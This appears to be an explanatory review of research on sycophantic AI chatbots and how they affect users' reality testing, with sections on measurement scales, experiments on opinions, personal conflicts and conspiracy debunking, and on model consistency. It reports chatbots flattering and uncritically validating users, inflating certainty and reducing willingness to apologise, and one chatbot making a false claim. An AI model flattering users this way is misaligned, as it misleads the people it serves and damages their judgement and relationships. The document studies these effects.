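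A sycophantic chatbot might damage a user's judgement only on claims that support what she already thinks, and a test on unrelated subjects would miss this. Researchers can detect this damage by calculating d′ separately for claims that support the user's view and claims that oppose it.

People's sense of being well informed is different from their discernment. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* measured this sense separately, with statements such as having "a pretty good understanding" of current issues. A chatbot could easily raise that feeling without improving discernment.

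### Beliefs about how facts are known

Reality testing includes the willingness to rely on evidence as well as the ability to judge it. Someone who can tell good evidence from bad may still think a strong feeling is enough to decide what is true. Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs’ role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, developed three short questionnaires about such beliefs. People rate four statements in each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their score is the average rating.

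| Scale | Example statement | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Faith in intuition for facts | "I trust my initial feelings about the facts" | Reliance on gut feeling to decide what is true |
| Need for evidence | "A hunch needs to be confirmed with data" | A view that beliefs should match the evidence |
| Truth is political | "Facts are dictated by those in power" | A view that power determines what counts as fact |

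Garrett and Weeks tested the scales on representative samples of Americans in 2015 and 2016. A statistical model that included education, religious fundamentalism and political identity explained 22 per cent of the variation in conspiracy belief. Adding the three beliefs raised this to 42 per cent. The gain was only 3 to 6 percentage points for accuracy on four disputed issues, including climate change and vaccines. People with a higher need for evidence were more accurate on all four issues. Faith in intuition was related to accuracy on only one, whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

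Studies of chatbots need to account for how much these scores change without one. Garrett and Weeks questioned the same people in August and November 2016 and found correlations of 0.56 to 0.58 between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank. Some of the change was measurement noise, and the standard correction, dividing by the scales' internal consistency of roughly 0.8, raises the correlation to about 0.7. People's ranks therefore still seem to have shifted somewhat over three months of an election campaign. A researcher who saw similar shifts among chatbot users could not attribute them to the chatbot without a comparison group.

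Large changes within weeks are unlikely, though. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* describes such beliefs as forming in childhood and adolescence and staying relatively stable afterwards. The scales may be more useful at the start of a study, to identify the users who are most easily affected, than as its main outcome.

They also depend on people describing themselves accurately, which Garrett and Weeks acknowledge as a limitation. After three weeks, Anna would probably agree that she needs to be able to justify her beliefs with evidence, and she has collected a great deal of it, but all from one source. A person who lives under censorship may agree that those in power dictate the facts because they do dictate what her newspapers report.

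### Feeling that the chatbot sees it the same way

Anna's certainty may have come less from her views about evidence than from the sense that someone agreed with her. Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this feeling in *Merged Minds* (2021). After a conversation, people rate eight statements from 1 to 7, and their score is the average. The statements include "we developed a joint perspective", "we became more certain of the way we perceived things" and "we saw the world in the same way".

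There is good evidence that the scale measures something distinct in human relationships. Among 186 people with romantic partners, those who scored well above average had an 82 per cent chance of saying they had at some point felt their mind merge with their partner's, compared with 14 per cent for those who scored well below average. In diary studies, a version of the scale about the current day also detected changes within the same person fairly reliably, which is useful for studying a gradual process.

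Several statements don't fit conversations with a chatbot well. A chatbot can't think of something at the same moment as the user, because it waits for a message and then answers it. A user may reject "we shared the same thoughts and feelings" because she believes that software has neither, even though its agreement reassured her. Her low score would then reflect her opinions about machines. Conversely, a user might agree that "our conversation felt very real" because the voice sounded human, which would inflate the score.

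The statement about becoming more certain also causes a problem if researchers want to know whether felt agreement makes users surer of themselves. The score for felt agreement would already include certainty, which would inflate the correlation between the two. Researchers should leave that statement out and measure certainty separately.

A scale about a single topic is probably easier to adapt. Schmalbach, Hennemuth and Echterhoff (2019), in *A Tool for Assessing the Experience of Shared Reality*, tested the German version of a five-item scale with 522 people. In one study, a partner confirmed or contradicted participants' judgements of ambiguous social situations. *Shared Reality Can Reduce Stressor Reactivity* gives English wording for a similar scale, including "The other participant and I see the speech in the same way". Anna could rate whether she and the chatbot see her friend's behaviour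 in the same way, then answer a follow-up question about whether its agreement had made her surer.

Rossignac-Milon and colleagues also had observers rate conversations for signs of shared reality, such as partners saying "I was thinking the same thing" or finishing each other's ideas. With chatbots, observers would have to rate only the user's side, because developers have trained the chatbot to produce such phrases.

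A high score doesn't show harm by itself. In the same sample of 186 people, questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.64 with relationship satisfaction, and most people would feel lucky to have a partner who sees the world as they do. The feeling becomes a concern when it makes a user more certain even though she has learnt nothing new.

### Unusual beliefs

Researchers who worry about delusional spirals often use the Peters Delusions Inventory, a list of 21 yes-or-no questions about unusual beliefs, such as whether everyday events carry special personal messages. For every "yes", respondents rate how distressing the belief is, how much they think about it and how convinced they are of it. The number of "yes" answers gives a score from 0 to 21, and the total for each of the three ratings can reach 105.

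*How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a report by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys the public about AI, used the inventory in one of two samples, with 1,055 people from around the world. Those who scored higher were more likely to see chatbots as able to sense or perceive them (a correlation of 0.52) and to ask a chatbot to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed (0.37). Because everyone answered only once, the survey cannot show whether unusual beliefs lead people to chatbots or the other way round.

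The inventory would be a poor measure of ordinary drift. Anna's belief that a friend envies her is not delusional, and she could become completely certain of it without changing any of her answers. Even when a belief is on the list, the main score, which is the number of "yes" answers, can stay the same as the belief strengthens. If a user answers "yes" to two questions and her conviction rises from 2 to 5 on each, the main score remains 2 while the conviction score rises from 4 to 10. Researchers who use the inventory should report conviction, and they should not treat a low total as evidence that a chatbot has done no harm.

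Some questions also mean something different now. One is whether electrical devices such as computers can influence the way the respondent thinks. For someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening, "yes" may be the more realistic answer.

Researchers can still use the inventory to identify participants who need closer monitoring and to check whether a chatbot affects people with many unusual beliefs more than it affects others.

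### Checking, asking and revising

Questionnaires record what people believe or feel about themselves, but people may not know how they behave. Garrett and Weeks therefore recommend comparing questionnaire results with studies of behaviour. Researchers can observe whether users check sources, consult other people and revise their beliefs after a correction.

Researchers can measure whether users check a chatbot's claims by linking each claim to its source and recording how often users open the links. Opening a link doesn't prove that anyone read the page, so a better test includes a few sources that contradict the chatbot and counts how often users notice. A low rate of checking can be reasonable when the chatbot has been right before and little depends on the answer. Asking a second chatbot the same one-sided question is a weak check because it gives the user little independent evidence.

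Researchers could test whether users still consult others by offering them another person's account of the same events and recording who accepts. Users' opinions about such offers are a weak guide to whether they would accept one. In the Collective Intelligence Project survey, 77.4 per cent of users agreed that AI systems should offer alternative viewpoints or corrections when users discuss something inaccurate, but 37 per cent named "validation and understanding" as a main benefit of using them. People who scored higher on the delusions inventory were also more likely to hide from family and therapists how much they used AI, with a correlation of 0.42. Users who keep their conversations secret give other people no chance to disagree. But some users may consult nobody because they have nobody to consult, so researchers also need to record whether participants have someone to turn to.

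Revision after a correction comes closest to the definition of reality testing, but simply counting revisions gives high scores to people who accept any correction. Suppose researchers present each user with ten sound corrections and ten faulty ones. Farid changes his mind after eight of the sound ones and seven of the faulty ones. Greta changes hers after six sound ones and one faulty one. Farid revises more often, fifteen times to seven, but Greta is much better at telling sound corrections from faulty ones. Researchers can calculate d′ for corrections just as they do for claims, and compare the results for corrections that hurt the user's position with the results for those that help it.

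More revision doesn't necessarily mean better work in other tasks either. In a second experiment in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 198 people wrote emails and then revised them using a chatbot's feedback. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those who used the mildly sycophantic version added about 7, but the quality of their final emails did not differ detectably.

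### Whether a scale measures what its name promises

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Researchers usually build the case for this in several steps. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) is an example. The researchers wanted to rate how sycophantic a chatbot is on subjects without right answers. They began with 30 statements about the chatbot and discarded most after people had used them to rate conversations. The remaining eight fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

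They then checked whether the scale distinguished chatbots instructed to flatter and agree from chatbots instructed to challenge the user. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70. Finally, they found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic, so the scale may not fully separate flattery from kindness.

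These ratings describe the chatbot, not the user. The user questionnaires were validated before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that validation does not show that their scores respond to changes a chatbot causes. An equivalent test would need groups of users whose reality testing is known to differ. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle could supply two such groups, the people who saw only confirming examples and the people who saw random ones. If a questionnaire's scores did not differ between these groups, its results for Anna would be doubtful.

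A language model could estimate a person's score from her chat messages, which would cost less than a questionnaire. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, see promise in such estimates but warn that, without proper validation, they are only weak approximations that hold in particular contexts. The model may measure something other than the intended trait (a failure of construct validity) or only part of it (a failure of content validity). Methods developed mainly on Western populations may also mismeasure people from other cultures.

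Mitchell and colleagues add that a user who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. If Anna stops mentioning her brother, she may have made up with him or stopped speaking to him, and her messages could look the same in both cases. Likewise, a user who writes "you're right" may be convinced, or may just want to be polite or end the conversation.

Language models do better when everything they need is in the text. Rehani and colleagues had three models apply their scale to 838 conversations, and all three clearly separated the sycophantic chatbots from the challenging ones. But the models were rating the chatbot's behaviour, which is fully visible in a transcript, and the researchers had designed the two kinds of chatbot to be very different. The result doesn't show that a model can infer how certain a user privately is. Researchers could test that by comparing the model's estimates with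 ratings that users gave at the same time, then repeating the comparison with new users and topics.

### Satisfaction and felt control

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gives a strong reason to doubt that the user satisfaction ratings companies already collect would reveal harm. The researchers first tested the four chatbot versions on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly pressed for a different answer. People then rated the same versions after discussing the policy proposals.

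| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction, and lower than the default for trust |
| Default | 59.6% | Highest average for satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the default |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the default |

A company that relied on these ratings would have replaced the objective version first, and would have had no warning that the strongly sycophantic one gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. An ordinary accuracy test would not have separated the four versions either, because without pressure they all scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a test of general knowledge.

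Ratings did not fall when accuracy did, so high ratings cannot reassure us about accuracy. This does not prove that people prefer wrong answers, because they rated the chatbots after discussing opinions and never saw the factual test. The objective version may also have seemed colder, and the experiment did not separate its tone from its willingness to disagree.

Trust ratings have a similar weakness. Readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious and more when they found it enthusiastic, but uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust. A trust survey might therefore detect crude flattery but miss uncritical agreement, which worries researchers more.

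Satisfaction can also be a poor measure because some people evidently turn to AI even when it makes them uncomfortable. In the Collective Intelligence Project survey, people who scored higher on the delusions inventory were more likely to turn to AI for validation, but also more likely to feel patronised by it and suspicious of its support.

In the same survey, 61.3 per cent of users felt they had a lot of control or complete control over the direction and tone of their chatbot conversations. They may well be right, but users can direct a conversation without controlling its effect on them. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the user chooses which opinion to voice, and the sycophantic chatbot reports whatever supports it. As a chatbot follows her lead more closely, she will feel more in control but receive less independent evidence.

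The Collective Intelligence Project goes further than its data when it calls this feeling an illusion of control. It did not measure how much the chatbots influenced individual users, so it could not compare felt control with actual control. In its survey, 44.5 per cent of users said that AI made them more certain of their important beliefs, and 4.8 per cent said that it made them doubt those beliefs. For social media, the figures were 38.5 and 13.9 per cent. These are users' own impressions, and greater certainty is justified if the chatbot gave them good evidence, which only a test of their beliefs could show.

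The table lists the best available measure for each possible change in a user. Agreement between users needs a different method because researchers can only measure it by comparing people's answers.

| Possible change in the user | Best available measure | What to record alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence outruns knowledge | Belief tracking on claims with known answers, scored for calibration | Brier score and number of right answers |
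| Worse at telling true from false | d′ on equal numbers of true and false claims | Criterion, and separate results for claims that favour and oppose the user's view |
| Unjustified certainty where no answer is available | Repeated confidence ratings, counting falls as well as rises | Any new evidence the user has received |
| Less regard for evidence | The three scales of Garrett and Weeks | Actual checking of sources |
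| Feeling that the chatbot confirms one's view | Five-item scale for a single topic, reworded for chatbots | Certainty and satisfaction, each measured separately |
| Stronger unusual beliefs | Peters Delusions Inventory, including the conviction score | Score before the person began using the chatbot |
| Closed to correction | Responses to equal numbers of sound and faulty corrections | Whether each correction helps or hurts the user's position |
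| Withdrawal from other people's views | Acceptance of offers to hear another person's account | Whether the user has anyone to consult |

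## How much can one conversation change what people believe?

Experiments on people have so far used only a few of these measures. Researchers usually ask participants what they believe before and after a few minutes with a chatbot, then compare the change with that of a control group that had a different conversation or none. Average effects range from undetectable to about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some conversations left people more certain of what they already thought, and others made them doubt it.

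### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, discussed the subject briefly with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. One version of the chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's view, another had instructions to question it, and a third had no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

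According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the validating chatbot moved attitudes 2.68 percentage points further from neutral and raised certainty by 4.04 points. Both shifts are small. The researchers had expected the chatbot without special instructions to move attitudes further from neutral too, but it had no significant effect.

Accounts differ on whether the questioning chatbot lowered extremity and certainty. The paper's abstract reports that it lowered both, and Iyer puts the fall in extremity at 2.28 points. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that it lowered neither. The article may differ because it describes another version of the paper, which had not been peer reviewed.

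The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether the shift came from one-sided facts or from validation. When the chatbots could give facts, people who talked to a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a questioning one, but when the chatbots gave no facts, the two groups did not differ detectably. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, so they probably did not allow for the slant in what they heard.

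Personal conflicts are closer to Anna's case. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being the person in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a response that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

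Participants then rated how far they had been in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Conflict | Sense of being in the right, sycophantic minus non-sycophantic | Willingness to repair, sycophantic minus non-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
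| Participant's own | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), as published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* says that sycophancy reduced willingness to repair conflicts by up to 28 per cent, which matches the figure for imagined conflicts. The 10 per cent figure for people's own conflicts is the better guide to ordinary use.

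Both comparisons are between two chatbots, so they cannot show which one changed people's views. The percentages for participants' own conflicts imply that people rated how right they were at about 4.2 on average with the non-sycophantic chatbot and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference if these people would have rated themselves 4.2 without any conversation, but none of it if they would have rated themselves 5.2, in which case the other chatbot made them more self-critical. No one established who was right in these conflicts, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct.

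The experiments still show that a company's choice between two versions of a chatbot can affect how users judge their own behaviour. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Those models found the poster not at fault in 51 per cent of the Reddit cases where forum members had blamed the poster.

The chatbots' friendly tone doesn't seem to explain the results. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference (WTOP News, *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users*, 2026). The chatbots' omissions may matter more. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

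Ibrahim and colleagues used the same kind of chatbot in their experiment on warning banners. It took the user's side and was instructed not to suggest any step, such as an apology, unless the user asked about one. Besides the warning described earlier, the researchers tested a milder banner and a stronger one. The milder banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. The stronger one added to the earlier warning that such agreement harms relationships and well-being. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

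Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. With the strongest label, they could rule out an improvement that large in participants' willingness to repair, but with either explicit warning, they could not rule out an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations in participants' sense of being in the right.

None of the labels changed how much participants felt understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may influence people through these feelings, in which case a user could accept the warning and still be persuaded. Their experiment can't test that explanation, because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot.

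### Compared with no chatbot at all

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing $3 with a stranger, investing money and working out a tax bill. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, talk to one that behaved like a typical consumer product, or talk to a more sycophantic version.

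The main outcome was the gap in average giving between people who had started out leaning towards sharing little and those who had leaned towards sharing a lot. If the first group gave an average of $0.60 and the second gave $1.80, the gap would be $1.20. A chatbot that strengthened everyone's first inclination would widen it.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of the 30 decisions, 10 showed a statistically significant narrowing and only one showed a significant widening. Yet the chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the more sycophantic version, the gap did not differ significantly from the gap without a chatbot.

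Sycophancy therefore pulled people towards their first inclination, but useful information in the same conversations outweighed it. On decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants may already have thought of the arguments for their own side, and so learned more from the 38 per cent that supported the other side. This cannot happen in the ten-fact example, where every fact is equally new to the user. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap.

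But these participants had formed their leanings on unfamiliar problems only moments earlier, and each conversation lasted about three minutes. The suggested opening message also described the problem to the chatbot. Anna, by contrast, had been brooding for weeks, and her chatbot had only the information she gave it.

Unjustified confidence can also go unnoticed when the gap narrows. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 standard deviations where there was a correct answer and by 0.12 where the answer depended on their own preferences. Greater accuracy justifies some of the first increase, but there is no correct answer against which to check the second. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, an ordinary chatbot raised confidence even though nearly everyone failed to find the rule.

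### When the chatbot argues back

Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. Their 2026 follow-up, *Just the Facts*, tested why the method works by removing possible causes one at a time.

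Participants name a conspiracy theory they find convincing and describe the evidence that persuaded them. A language model condenses each account into a single statement, and participants rate their confidence that it is true from 0 to 100. They then talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. The researchers analysed only people whose first rating was at least 50.

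The table gives the results of the first experiment, with 1,290 people, whose ratings averaged about 82 before the conversation.

| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
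| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Belief rated before participants described their evidence | 10.3 |
| Rated statement omitted the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly less effective than the standard one. It still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 for the other versions. It was as warm as the standard chatbot, so warmth without evidence had little effect.

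The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so tone, length or apparent neutrality could still have moderate effects. Removing the evidence also removed the sources and much of the precision, so the results don't show which part of a factual argument matters most.

In a second experiment, with 903 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points. Belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. The control group was needed because people selected for high ratings tend to give somewhat lower ones the next time anyway. Among those who started above the midpoint, 23.1 per cent ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. A single message tailored to the participant's belief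 lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect does not require a dialogue.

### Whether the order of the questions creates the effect

In the original procedure, participants described their evidence just before they first rated the belief. Describing it might briefly strengthen their confidence. If that raised someone's rating from its usual 72 to 82, a later return to 72 would look as if the chatbot had lowered it by 10 points. Describing the evidence might instead expose its weaknesses and lower the first rating, which would make the chatbot seem less effective than it was.

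To test whether describing their evidence affected people's confidence in a belief, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had one group rate the belief before describing the evidence. This group's first ratings averaged 82.5, not significantly different from 80.5 in the standard group, which described its evidence first. Ratings then fell by similar amounts, 10.3 and 10.9 points respectively. After adjustment for first ratings, the data were compatible with a fall in the rate-first group up to about 5 points smaller or 3 points larger than in the standard group, so the order could have some influence but is unlikely to account for most of the fall.

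The control group in the second experiment is further evidence against this explanation. Its members also described their evidence before the first rating. If doing so had only briefly inflated their confidence, their ratings should have dropped during the conversation about cats and dogs, but the ratings hardly changed.

The wording of the statement may also have exaggerated the drop in belief, because it often included the participant's own reasons. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave might accept a correction about the flag and lower her rating of a statement that mentioned it, while still believing the landing was faked. When the researchers left such evidence out of the statement, belief still fell by 13.3 points, so participants were not just conceding a detail.

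### When few facts are available

If evidence is so important, the method should work less well just after an event, when investigators know little. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people after the first event and 1,042 after the second, all of whom held conspiratorial views of the event. Half talked to a chatbot that tried to reduce their belief, a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts, and a quarter debated cats and dogs with a chatbot.

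In both experiments, the conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated conversation did and about 6 points more than the list did. These results and the strong effect of a single tailored message suggest that answering a person's own reasons matters more than giving general information or having a long exchange.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, the chatbot relied less on factual rebuttal than in conversations about older theories, and put more emphasis on how much was still unknown. Participants became less sure of a plot, but their trust in the official explanation did not rise detectably, which is sensible when little is known. After Kirk's death, when investigators had released more information, trust in the official explanation rose by about 5 points compared with the unrelated conversation.

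In 34 conversations from the second experiment, the chatbot wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not materially change the immediate results, but the error shows the risk of giving a chatbot a conclusion to defend while the news is still developing.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in what researchers told the chatbot to do. The table below compares chatbot conversations with no conversation or an unrelated one, except for personal conflicts.

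| Chatbot's instructions | Political opinions | Decisions | Personal conflicts | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | No significant rise in extremity | Gap 0.22 standard deviations narrower | Not tested | Not tested |
| Support the user | Extremity up 2.7 points | No significant change in the gap | About 1 point more in the right, on a 7-point scale, than with a non-sycophantic chatbot | Not tested |
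| Challenge the user | Extremity down 2.3 points, though accounts differ | Not tested | Non-sycophantic chatbot used only for comparison | Belief down about 13 points |

Effect sizes are hard to compare across columns. The conspiracy experiments selected people who already believed the theory, so someone who rated their belief at 82 out of 100 could fall by 82 points but rise by only 18. A political opinion that is already extreme also has little room to become more extreme.

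Both lines of research nevertheless suggest that facts change people's minds. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts affected political attitudes and validation affected enjoyment. In *Just the Facts*, factual argument reduced conspiracy belief, while rapport made no detectable difference. Because people respond to evidence, they can abandon a false theory, but a chatbot that selects its facts can also sway them. In the experiment described earlier, a chatbot arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief in them about as much as arguing against them lowered it.

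Lower belief in conspiracy theories does not prove that people got better at telling true theories from false ones, because the researchers did not compare the chatbot's effect on the two. They could do so by including some real conspiracies and checking whether belief in those also falls.

Whether a claim can be checked seems to matter less than one might expect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between decisions with a correct answer and decisions that depended on preferences. The conversations about the attempt on Trump also worked when there was little to check. The information a chatbot has beyond what the user tells it may matter more. Its training data includes a great deal about the moon landing, and a description is enough for it to analyze an investment problem, but it has only the participant's side of a quarrel. Researchers could test this by giving half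 of the chatbots the other person's account and keeping everything else the same.

The remaining difference is who chooses the conclusion. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers chose it before the conversation, and the chatbot argued for it even when the participant objected. A sycophantic chatbot takes its conclusion from the user, so someone who brings it a conspiracy theory may receive equally detailed support for that theory. The benefits in these experiments show what a chatbot can do when its developers or researchers give it a well-founded position to defend, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the user supplies the position.

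### Persistence, repetition and choice

Researchers in the sycophancy experiments took their final measurements right after the conversation, so participants who felt vindicated may have reconsidered within hours. The evidence on conspiracy theories is better, since the reduction in belief that Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 was still there two months later. That doesn't show that the effects of flattery last equally long. A factual correction gives people an argument they can remember, whereas the feeling of being right may fade, or their later thinking may reinforce it.

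Researchers have also tested for effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked 270 of the original participants about a second attempt. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth. But in the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, with 872 people, researchers found no significant effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

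Small effects could become large if they accumulate. If each evening's conversation made an opinion 2.68 points more extreme, the average that Iyer reports for one session, the total shift after fifteen evenings would be about 40 points with no fading. It would be about 21 points if a tenth of the accumulated shift faded between conversations, and about 5 points if half did. This calculation assumes that every conversation has the same effect, but the second might do less than the first because the user has heard the arguments, or more because the chatbot remembers her position. A single-session study cannot measure how much of the shift fades or how the effect changes with repetition, so multi-week trials are needed.

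Single-session experiments also assign people to conversations they might never have started. Researchers paid participants in the conspiracy experiments, who signed up without knowing the subject. A committed believer at home has little reason to start such a conversation. In the experiment on the attempt on Trump, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, compared with 3 from a group about half its size that had an unrelated conversation. In the Kirk experiment, dropout rates were similar across groups, so people do not always quit when a chatbot argues with them.

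In these studies, whether people preferred sycophantic chatbots depended on the alternative. Rathje and colleagues found that participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the sycophantic ones. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic responses 9 per cent higher in quality and were more willing to return. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already agreed with them most of the time. Perhaps people like agreement up to a point, and ordinary chatbots are already close to that point.

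Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that people sought advice on the decisions where the chatbot was most likely to reinforce their first inclination. But participants were choosing which unfamiliar problem to discuss, and none had a quarrel like Anna's to return to. She went back most evenings because the previous conversation had felt right, and an experiment that assigns everyone to one conversation leaves out the choice to go back.

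## Do different users end up with different facts?

Two groups can both become better informed and still agree less than before. Suppose two book clubs answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about the economy in January and again in June, after months of asking chatbots about it. In January, both clubs answer questions 1 to 5 correctly and the rest incorrectly, so they agree on all ten. In June, one club answers only questions 1 to 7 correctly, and the other answers only questions 4 to 10 correctly. Each club has gone from five correct answers to seven, but they now agree on only four questions.

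| Month | Northern club right on | Southern club right on | Accuracy of each club | Agreement between clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 50% | 100% |
| June | 1 to 7 | 4 to 10 | 70% | 40% |

In June the clubs agree only on questions 4 to 7. On each of the other six questions, one club is right and the other is wrong. A knowledge test would show clear progress, but the clubs could no longer discuss the economy without first arguing about the facts.

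Accuracy limits how much people can disagree, but the limit is tight only when accuracy is high. If two groups each answer a share *a* of yes-or-no questions correctly, and *a* is at least a half, they must agree on at least 2*a* − 1 of the questions. At 70 per cent accuracy the minimum is 40 per cent, so the clubs disagree as much as that accuracy allows. At 95 per cent the minimum is 90 per cent. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since in January the clubs gave the same wrong answer to five questions.

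Chatbots could divide users by giving them different facts, or by presenting the same facts in ways that lead them to different beliefs. Researchers have mostly studied chatbots' answers and users' views in separate experiments.

### What one model tells a hundred people

Factual consistency is how similar a model's facts are when different users ask it the same question. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured it for 25 models in *ConsistencyAI*. They drew 100 personas from a set of fictional people that NVIDIA had modelled on US census data. In each request, a persona described their age, sex, home city, job, education, personality and cultural background, then asked for five facts about one of 15 topics, such as housing costs, abortion access or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Every persona asked every model about every topic, for a total of 37,500 requests.

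To compare the responses, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two lists **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|).

Identical responses score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. A hundred personas make 4,950 pairs for each model and topic. A model's overall score is its average similarity across pairs and topics.

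Consistency scores ranged from 0.6719 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.9137 for xAI's Grok-4, with a mean of 0.8555. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an outlier, as the next lowest score was 0.7878. Banyas and colleagues use the mean as their benchmark, so a model that passes is more consistent than average but may still not be consistent enough.

Political controversy did not predict which topics varied most. Responses about the US trade deficit were the most consistent, at 0.9245, followed by those about crime rates among illegal immigrants, at 0.8768. Responses about housing costs were the least consistent, at 0.8208. Banyas and colleagues suggest that the supply of sources affects consistency. The government publishes standard trade figures every month, whereas its house price index contains thousands of series for different regions and periods, and a model can pick different ones each time.

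### Tailoring and chance

A model can give two users different facts without tailoring its answers to them. Most chatbots generate their wording partly at random, so one person who asks the same question twice may get different answers. If a topic has twenty equally good facts and a model picks five at random for each user, two users will share an average of only 1.25 facts.

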